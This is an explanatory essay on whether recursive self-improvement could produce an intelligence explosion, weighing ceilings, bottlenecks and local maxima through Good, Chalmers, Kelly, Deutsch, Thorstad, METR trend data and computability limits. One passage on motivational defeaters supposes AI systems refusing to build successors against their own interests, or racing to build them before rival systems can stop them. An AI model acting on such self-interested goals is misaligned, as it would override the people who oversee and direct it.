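# Limits to the growth of intelligence: ceilings, plateaus and resource barriers for self-improving minds

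## Three questions about room for growth among possible minds

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable system, which then does the same, with or without human involvement. If this makes capability rise very fast, to far above the human level, the result is an intelligence explosion. Whether one could happen depends partly on how much room there is to improve. Human minds may be near the limit of what any thinking system can achieve, or very far below it. Even if there is plenty of room, progress may be slow.

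### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers usually quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

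In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the argument that building a machine more intelligent than any human would lead to a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. The first machine would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than any humans can design. Since humans designed it, it could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on.

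Machines can become ever more intelligent without passing a fixed limit. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale, the next 110, then 115, with each gain half the one before, every machine designs a better one but none ever reaches 120. The chain could also end, because each step assumes that a better machine is possible, and at the top of the range none would be, however brilliant the designer. Good's famous passage doesn't specify a stopping point or the size of the steps, so it fits both a process that stops just above the best human and one that continues until it reaches physical limits. Computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) made a related point about the start of the chain in *Self-improving AI*. Even if humans can build a machine equal to themselves, and that machine can build another equal, it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit.

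A few years before the famous passage, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered that machines might become extremely useful for information retrieval and translation while their work stayed uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He called this a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that it did not exist. That ceiling lies below gifted humans, so even if Good was right, there could be another one higher up. A footnote comes closer to addressing a higher ceiling, suggesting that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as firms and countries can be too large. Good preferred more mundane explanations for why people are not cleverer, such as the size a human head can reach. On the same page as Good's "odds on" remark, an editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial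 intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. This worry is about speed, so it needs a separate answer.

### The space of possible minds

To ask whether intelligence has an upper limit, we need to say which minds the limit applies to. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman described a suitable set in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds". This space contains every design for a thinking system that could exist, and human minds are a small part of it. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," Sloman wrote, as quoted by the science writer Philip Ball (2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes the animals of this planet, any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and all those that people might build.

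Sloman expected the space of possible minds to have many extremes and to be "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum, not any kind of continuum", in a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2022). A bacterium, a chess program and a mathematician do not fall on a single scale, so anyone who asks about the top has to choose a measure first, and different measures may have different tops. Chalmers knew this, but assumed for simplicity that some measure gives every system an intelligence value. For self-improvement, the measure that matters most is how good a mind is at the research and engineering that produce the next mind.

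Intelligence could have an upper limit even if there are infinitely many possible minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treated every mind as a program, and so as a binary number. Given a mind whose favourite number is 7, we can make a copy thatprefers 8, then another that prefers 9, and so on forever. It follows that there are infinitely many minds and no largest one, though Yampolskiy added that physics may limit how large a mind anything could run. But a mind that prefers 8 is no cleverer than one that prefers 7, and infinitely many minds could all fall below a low ceiling of intelligence. Yampolskiy also uses a picture from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which all of humanity is a tiny circle in one corner of a huge map of possible minds. The size of the circle doesn't show how much more intelligent than humans other minds could be.

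Nobody has worked out how intelligent a mind can be. In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly called us "totally ignorant" of the range of possible intelligences, since people have not yet mapped even the intelligence of animals. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) mapped part of that range. They arranged cells, slime moulds, brains, robots and pairings of humans with AI on three maps, and found clusters with large empty regions between them. For organisms without neurons, they argue that the empty regions are mostly designs nobody has tried, because evolution used a narrow set and laboratories favour familiar materials. If the same holds for brains, the cleverest known mind is weak evidence about the cleverest possible one. But that map only places systems relative to one another and doesn't measure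 the distances between them, so it cannot show how far humans are from the top.

Three questions remain about the space of possible minds. Does it have a top? If so, how far above human minds is it? And what limits the speed of the climb? An answer to one does not settle the others. If the top is low and the climb is fast, an intelligence explosion would end early. If the top is high and the climb is slow, steady progress could continue for centuries. Chalmers likewise holds that an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of processing speed are logically independent.

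### Ceilings, rate limits and local maxima

A *ceiling* is a level of capability that a process of improvement cannot pass. The top of the space is a ceiling for every process, but a particular process can have a lower one. Hall gives the example of AM and Eurisko, two early learning programs by Douglas Lenat that seemed to work well and then "ran out of steam". Decades of such failures led many researchers to conclude that the idea of a machine improving itself without bound was a fallacy. Hall agreed that many particular programs could not do this, but he thought the interesting question was whether the same was true of all possible programs.

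A *rate limit* caps how fast capability rises without capping how high it can go. One common kind is a *bottleneck*, an input to progress that is harder to speed up than the others and so sets the pace. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" explains the term using the narrow neck of a bottle, which sets the rate at which liquid leaves it. If one cycle of improvement needs nine months of thinking and three months of testing, the cycle will still take a little over three months even when the thinking is a thousand times faster.

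A *local maximum* is a design that no small change improves, although better designs exist further away. Kelly pictures a landscape of many hills, where perfecting itself on one hill prevents a mind from crossing to a higher one. But he suggests that a mind unable to design its superior might still set up conditions in which a superior mind evolves.

All of these can produce a *plateau*, a stretch in which improvement stops or nearly stops. An observer can see a plateau without knowing its cause, which may or may not be a true ceiling.

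An invented example shows how hard it is to find out why growth has slowed. Three systems start with a score of 1, and each doubles its score every year until it reaches a limit. The first has a ceiling of 12. The second depends on laboratory trials, which limit it to gaining at most 4 points a year. The third has a design that small changes cannot improve beyond 12. In year 8 its builders replace that design with one that scores only 6 at first and then doubles its score every year.

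| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bottleneck | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 40 |
| Local maximum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 48 |

Up to year 3, an observer sees perfect doubling and no sign of a limit. In year 4 all three systems slow by the same amount, so their records are still identical. The bottlenecked system diverges in year 5. The other two match until year 8, when they separate because somebody tried another design and accepted a worse score for a while. Testing the old design for more years would only have extended the flat line.

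Real growth curves bend gradually, which makes it even harder to tell early on whether growth has a ceiling. On the logistic curve, the standard S-shape for growth towards a ceiling, the growth rate at capability *c* is *r*(1 − *c*/*K*), where *r* is the rate of unhindered growth and *K* is the ceiling. At one hundredth of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one, a difference that few capability tests are good enough to detect.

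Epidemics pose the same problem. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when the lockdown had begun to slow the spread. The fit gave a 26% chance that the measures would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the growth. The peak came around 18 April, after Spain had tightened its lockdown. The uncertainty persisted when the researchers fed the model artificial data with no errors, so better data would not have removed it.

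In AI the argument is over a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that growth in 2025 had kept to the earlier exponential trend. In February Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, and found that growth had stopped accelerating on 6 June 2025. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340. The gap overstates the S-curve's advantage, because the S-curve has more adjustable parameters and an error in raw time units depends mostly on how well a curve matches the newest few models. The three researchers wrote that data alone cannot rule out either shape. A reanalysis on the forum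 LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), supports this, finding that four shapes fit about equally well. The exponential one reaches tasks of 125 years of human work in about 2032, while the one with a ceiling almost never reaches tasks of a month.

Later models are evidence against the S-curve, at least as Ge and colleagues drew it. Such a curve stops accelerating at half its final height, and theirs did so in June 2025, so it put the ceiling at twice that month's level. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's plot rose exponentially through its last point, Claude Mythos in May 2026. At the LessWrong estimate of one doubling about every four months, that point is several times the June 2025 level. A ceiling well above the 2026 models would still fit the record.

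### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

Estimates of the room for growth are often given in units of computing. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, and an *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten. Hall estimated from Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, that machines become 1,000 times as fast at the same cost over ten years. If programmers also find methods in those ten years that do the same work with a hundredth of the operations, effective compute grows by a factor of 1,000 × 100, or 100,000. That is five orders of magnitude, three from hardware plus two from software. Thirteen orders of magnitude is a factor of ten trillion.

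Effective compute is an input, so 100,000 times as much of it need not make a mind 100,000 times as capable by any measure. Hall calculated that a human-level program running 1,000 times faster could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. He treated whether it could learn without limit as a separate question, because the same program on a faster computer only reaches the same results sooner. He thought chimpanzees could work forever without building an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee that thinks 1,000 times faster would presumably fail too. Extra compute can also be used to run a larger system or train one for longer, but people have to measure how much capability that adds.

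Proofs in logic and the theory of computation bear on whether intelligence has a ceiling, since they can show that some abilities are beyond every mind. Physics limits how much computing any mind could do, so it bears on both whether there is a ceiling and how high it might be. Comparisons of human and machine performance also bear on how high the ceiling might be, as do philosophical arguments for a limit near the human level, including the obstacles that Chalmers lists. The speed of growth depends on how fast anyone can gather energy and materials. Growth models such as those of the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates of past returns to AI research, and observations from inside AI companies also bear mainly on speed. Such evidence can show that growth is slow without showing that the ceiling is low. For example, the bottlenecked system in the table grows by a smaller percentage every year after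 the third, but it has no ceiling.

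## Philosophical arguments about a limit near the human level

If human intelligence is close to the highest possible, recursive self-improvement would stop soon after it began. Chalmers thinks this unlikely. His 2010 paper splits the case for an intelligence explosion into steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step fails.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* for one more intelligent than any human, and *AI++* for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades more, unless a "defeater" prevents this. A defeater is anything, such as a war or a decision to stop, that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

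Chalmers's main reason for expecting AI is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should do it faster. In 2012, replying to 26 articles about his paper, he relied less on this second argument because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck. Beings who owed their existence to that luck would still observe that evolution had succeeded.

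Chalmers's argument that AI will lead to AI+ depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible.

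Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes many successive improvements, and Chalmers argues for this step using a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans build a machine with δ times their own intelligence. According to the thesis, it can design systems δ times as intelligent as any that humans can design, so its successor can have at least δ² times human intelligence. After *n* generations, machines can have at least δⁿ times human intelligence. If δ is 1.1, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

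The thesis only has to hold within one family of designs that people can reach, for as many generations as the climb in intelligence takes. Chalmers's argument also doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. Any ability will do if systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with more of it, and he suggests programming. This answers part of the case that Kelly makes in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, another essay on The Technium. Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and he points out that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Unlike that kind of memory, programming ability may well help a system build another that programs better.

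At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers what may be a parody of Good's argument. If we train a teacher who surpasses every existing one, that teacher can train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" follows. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the brain may limit how far teaching can go. Designers of AI can change the brain itself, so they may escape that limit. Still, the two arguments have the same form, and few people expect a teaching explosion, so the form alone cannot make an intelligence explosion likely, and the proportionality thesis has to be true of AI design in particular.

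### Structural obstacles

Chalmers lists three "structural obstacles" that could keep any ability from amplifying itself in this way: limits in intelligence space, failure of takeoff and diminishing returns.

*Limits in intelligence space* would mean that humans are already at or near the highest possible intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may set an upper limit, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, though a critic of Chalmers, also said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Another critic, the logician Selmer Bringsjord, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so intelligence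 could grow a great deal within it.

History seems to support Chalmers. On an evolutionary timescale, people built cities and computers soon after they became clever enough to do so, which suggests that human intelligence is near the minimum required. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, explains the timing differently: he thinks our ancestors were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years, while their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, lack of intelligence did not hold them back, and the date of the first cities is weak evidence about how clever a species must be to build them. This would weaken one reason for thinking humans are near the bottom of the range of possible intelligence, but it gives no reason to think they are near the top.

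Kelly asks what evidence we have "that the limit is not us". He notes that temperature, speed and every other known physical dimension are finite, and concludes that reason is probably finite too. But a finite limit can be far above the human level, just as the speed of light is finite but over 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter. Kelly's own examples also count against a human maximum, since he says that squirrels, calculators and search engines each surpass people at something. He argues that no single mind will surpass people at everything, because every design involves trade-offs, but recursive self-improvement only requires a mind to surpass people at designing minds.

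*Failure of takeoff* would mean that better minds are possible but humans are not clever enough to build one. Kelly, on The Technium, takes this possibility seriously. He distinguishes minds that can imagine a greater mind, minds that can design one, and minds that can design one that designs a greater mind still. He places humans at least in the first group and doesn't know whether they belong in the others. He pictures a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs, where a series of minds might climb four rungs and then reach a gap too wide to cross. Chalmers thinks that people's ability to program, and their prospects of emulating brains and then improving on them, are good initial evidence that humans can achieve takeoff. Since he wrote, METR has recorded rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. This supports his view on programming, but a wide gap could still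 lie higher up the ladder.

Chalmers considers *diminishing returns* perhaps the most serious of these obstacles. He imagines a 10% increase in intelligence that leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. From a starting level of 100, successive generations reach 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and no later generation passes 121.4, even if far better minds are possible.

A lot depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The table gives the results for five patterns, each starting with a gain of 10%.

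| Gain in each generation | Generations to double | Final level, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 8 | No limit |
| 99% of the previous gain | 8 | About 17,000 |
| 90% of the previous gain | 12 | 2.65 |
| Half the previous gain | Never doubles | 1.21 |
| 10% divided by the generation number | About 620 | No limit |

If each gain is 99% as large as the last, the process has a ceiling 17,000 times the starting level, and its first eight generations look almost the same as steady growth. In the last row the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. They shrink forever, but there is no ceiling, though progress becomes extremely slow unless the generations also get shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a process whose gains shrink in the same proportions but which reaches infinity in finite time because its generations shorten quickly enough.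 So even if returns to intelligence diminish, the ceiling may be far away or absent.

McDermott objected that if the gains shrink exponentially, intelligence approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this case, because a machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it improves on the last by at least a fixed amount. He is right about the logic, but a definition cannot guarantee that anyone can build the next machine, which is the question the proportionality thesis addresses.

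Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human is relatively small, yet seems to be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The first is that the example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The second is that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Thorstad thinks many contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far less able to design computers, and adds that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both objections are good. Turing's computer wasn't a designer, and the thesis requires gains that pass from one designer to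 the next.

Chalmers also thinks that even if gains in intelligence diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### Local maxima

Self-improvement could also stop at a local maximum, where every small change makes the design worse. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because intelligence space has so many dimensions. If each of 20 possible changes had an independent 50% chance of making a design worse, only about one design in a million would be a local maximum. But the changes aren't independent. Kelly's rule that designers face trade-offs implies that improving one ability often damages another, and the more often that happens, the more local maxima there are.

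Designers can also see a promising region some distance away and build there without first building everything in between, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping". In Kelly's own example, people took their inspiration for flight from birds, which mostly flap their wings, but built machines with propellers and fixed wings.

But Kelly doubts that every mind can make such leaps. He thinks reaching a higher hill depends more on the type of mind than on its power. Some minds might grow steadily stronger in one direction and be unable to change course. This could happen to any particular line of machines, but it would stop progress near the human level only if it were true of every type of mind that people can build. Kelly expects millions or billions of types, which makes it more likely that at least one can make the leap. He also suggests that a mind that cannot might let a better one evolve.

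Chalmers admits that some regions may be unreachable by climbing or leaping, but he thinks the two together can still take designers far beyond ordinary human abilities. Neither he nor Kelly has measured the landscape, but Kelly's picture gives more reason to expect that some lines of improvement will get stuck than that all of them will get stuck near the human level.

### Correlation and manifestation obstacles

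An ability could amplify itself without improving other abilities much. Machines might become ever better programmers while making little progress in science, war or diplomacy. Chalmers calls this a *correlation obstacle* and regards the strength of the links between abilities as an open question, but he points out that the links can be indirect. A brilliant designer of minds who knew nothing about medicine could still build a system that did.

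Kelly also objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells grow at their own pace, so many biology experiments take months or years however clever the biologist is. Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He thinks that inventing better minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. This is an argument for a limit on the rate of progress, since slow experiments don't prevent a patient researcher from eventually reaching a very high level. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

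*Manifestation obstacles* arise when a system could build a better successor but doesn't. Some are due to circumstances, such as a war ending technological progress or resources running out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature. Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies will be enough for many generations of AI+, and that such machines would probably find new ways to exploit energy.

Other defeaters are motivational, and Chalmers considers these the most likely. People may not want to build AI+, or governments may ban it. When he discussed this at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Machines may also decline to build more intelligent successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they conclude that such successors would be against their interests. A single AI+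 that badly wanted to create greater machines might be enough to get them built, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might otherwise be able to stop it.

If machines stopped improving for such reasons, their intelligence would plateau, possibly not far above the human level. The plateau would not be evidence of how intelligent a mind can be, and it could end as soon as somebody decided differently.

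### The universality argument

Deutsch believes that people can build machines that think, but he rejects the idea that they could be so much better at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can equalise speed and memory.

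The hardware part of this argument relies on the theory of computation, in which one suitable machine can run any program if it has enough time and memory. The software part relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism of them. Deutsch uses "thinking" to mean creating explanations, and he holds that every thinking being must do this in fundamentally the same way. If he is right, there is no higher kind of thinking for a machine to discover.

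The hardware part is much better established than the software part. A patient person with enough paper could carry out the steps of any program by hand, but might not understand what the program was doing. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that a person could come to understand any explanation. He supports it with Popper's account of knowledge rather than a proof like those in the theory of computation.

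In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch responds to the contrary view of the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees thinks that, just as apes cannot comprehend quantum mechanics, humans might be unable to comprehend something that extraterrestrials can, however much hardware we add to our brains. Deutsch replies that any special brain part needed for the idea would just be a computer exchanging signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so a person without it could be fitted with an artificial device that did the same job. But this reply allows that people might need the device to grasp the idea, so its claim about augmented humans is weaker than a claim about humans as they are.

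Patel noted that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where they cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked Deutsch whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, apart from people with brain defects, they could have learned to, because the differences lie in culture and interests, which he counts as software. Patel found hardware a simpler explanation, since the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that some unknown feature of how adults treat children might produce the same result. Even if Deutsch is right, people with equally good hardware differ enormously in what they achieve in a lifetime. A machine with much better software than any human's could likewise achieve far more than anyone, although people could in principle catch up.

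A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* also objected to the word "universal", arguing that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal and that no brain has that. A finite memory limits which theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. People may also be unable to change some of their wiring, such as innate structures for language. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan argues that human minds also have a built-in commitment to dividing the world into subject and object, and that an AI without our biological heritage could do without it. That would be a difference in kind, though it isn't clear that it would make a mind better at engineering.

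Even if Deutsch is right that the only lasting differences between minds are speed and memory, those differences could be decisive. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. He thinks it would be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if it used no methods that humans lack. The example leaves out Kelly's point about experiments. The real project had to build factories to make uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have finished those in a second. For work that consists only of thinking, even a 1,000-fold speed-up would shorten five years to less than two days.

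Reliability can have a similar effect. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A planner who gets 5% of steps wrong will succeed about 0.6% of the time, while one who gets 0.1% wrong will succeed about 90% of the time, even though both are capable of every step. Extra computing helps less with other problems. If every further move in a game doubles the number of possibilities, a player who thinks 1,000 times faster can search only about ten moves further ahead.

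Deutsch expects people to keep up with the machines by using the same technology. Patel doubts that human speed and memory are so easy to expand, and Chalmers expects enhanced brains to fall behind as long as they keep a biological core. But if Deutsch is right, people will keep up by moving far beyond present human abilities. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt that some thoughts are forever closed to humans, but it doesn't support a ceiling near today's human level.

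### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence and that it makes sense to compare the two. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He warns that rapid growth often fades. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

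Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He argues that sustained growth on this scale would be extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence, and showing that it is physically possible is not enough. This demand is fair, but how much evidence is needed depends on how fast the growth is supposed to be. Chalmers allowed decades for each stage. If each generation takes a year and brings a 10% gain, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 years without any rise in the growth rate. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years.

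The economist Robin Hanson told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that this growth would be too slow, because IQ scores rise by about three points a decade. That adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ levels of intelligence but far short of AI++.

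Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, and the records of drug development, farming and chip-making fit this pattern. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves. He also expects bottlenecks in mining materials, building factories and generating power. Physical constraints, such as the size of atoms and the heat that circuits give off, will rule out some ways of making progress altogether.

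Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown as fast, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to equate effective compute with intelligence, but it is less useful for predicting the shape of future growth, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this point about scales in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

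Thorstad also examines an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which makes growth faster than exponential. In support, he imagines systems that double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought roughly matched the historical record. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant and that intelligence did not double along with hardware capacity.

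Most of these reasons concern how fast intelligence can grow. Harder problems and slow factories would slow a machine's progress without limiting the level it could eventually reach. Physical constraints could set a ceiling, but Thorstad doesn't place one near the human level, and he says his reasons don't make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible.

### Where the dispute turns on facts

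Even if ideas get harder to find, progress will slow only if the supply of research fails to keep up. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also lets AI systems do twice as much research in the same time. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so growth accelerates. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research, it takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and growth slows. We cannot determine by philosophical argument which of these is closer to the truth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a numerical version of the condition, in which software progress alone produces an explosion only if a measure of the returns to research is greater than 1.

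Another factual question is how much research a large number of AI systems can do. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer sceptics such as Thorstad partly by defending a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis, which they argue has better support than the strong version and is nearly as worrying. They also model the conditions for stronger growth, assuming by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A commenter objected that copies of one system lack the varied ideas and training of a team of different people. Kirk-Giannini replied that ordinary hiring has diminishing returns too, because a growing company has to accept less able engineers, while every copy of one talented engineer, "Ava", is as good as the first. The commenter answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share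 all of Ava's blind spots. Both effects are plausible, and only measurements of such teams could show which is larger.

In 2012 Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it and on the structure of intelligence space. Testing the thesis would also require measurements of how good each AI system is at designing AI and how much it improves the next system. A single comparison, like the one between Turing and an average person, can show at most one gain. Researchers would need a series of comparisons to tell whether gains hold steady, shrink by a hundredth each time or halve each time.

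## What logic and the theory of computation rule out for any mind

Mathematicians have proved some limits on intelligence, so we don't need measurements to establish them. Each proof applies to every mind that meets its assumptions, including minds nobody has built yet. For each limit, we also have to ask how far above the human level it still allows a mind to go.

### Undecidable problems

The best-known limit of this kind goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. The *halting problem* is to work out, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case.

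Suppose that a program H could always predict correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. If H predicts that the program stops, D runs forever, and if H predicts that it runs forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong in at least this case.

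Mathematicians call such problems *undecidable*. The proof covers any mind whose answers a computer could reproduce. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) assumes that a computer could reproduce everything in nature, including human minds. If so, neither machines nor humans can get past the limit by redesigning themselves.

The limit only affects a mind that has to be right about every program. For example, a program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one. For more than 350 years nobody knew whether such a program would stop, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s and showed that it never would. Cleverer minds can settle more cases like this one, though none can settle every case.

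The halting problem has no best possible solver. Suppose H never gives a wrong answer but gives no answer for some programs. When D receives its own text, either answer from H would be wrong, so H gives none, and D waits forever. We can therefore tell that D never stops, although H can't. Adding that fact to H makes a better solver, but there will be another program that the new solver can't decide. Each step may add only one useless fact, so the series doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion, but undecidability sets no level at which improvement has to end.

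### Perfect play and rising costs

Some simple games have a top level of play. Hutter's example is tic-tac-toe, where a player who plays optimally never loses and no intelligence can do better. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), gives the example of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007 by showing that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw. Against a perfect opponent, a superintelligent checkers player would draw, just as the program that solved the game would. It might still win more often than that program against weak opponents by setting better traps.

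Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end and choose the best, but there are far too many lines for anyone to do this. Players can therefore keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the time needed to work out perfect play in chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof covers every method, including ones nobody has thought of. But it only describes how the time grows as boards get larger, so it doesn't give a minimum time for the ordinary 64-square board.

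The work needed to solve many practical problems seems to grow in the same way. The *satisfiability problem* is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that a given list of conditions is met. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more variables in the same time. But a cleverer method might need far fewer steps.

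### Proved limits and assumed limits

*P* is the class of problems that a program can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *NP* is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Satisfiability is in NP, and if it is also in P, so is everything else in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it.

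Yampolskiy wrote that if P and NP are different, some problems will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware rather than from higher intelligence. The second claim doesn't follow. Suppose a cleverer method reduces the number of steps for a problem with *n* variables from 2^*n* to 2^(*n*/10). The growth is still exponential, so P and NP can still be different, but the same computer can handle ten times as many variables in the same time, which no plausible amount of extra hardware would achieve with the old method.

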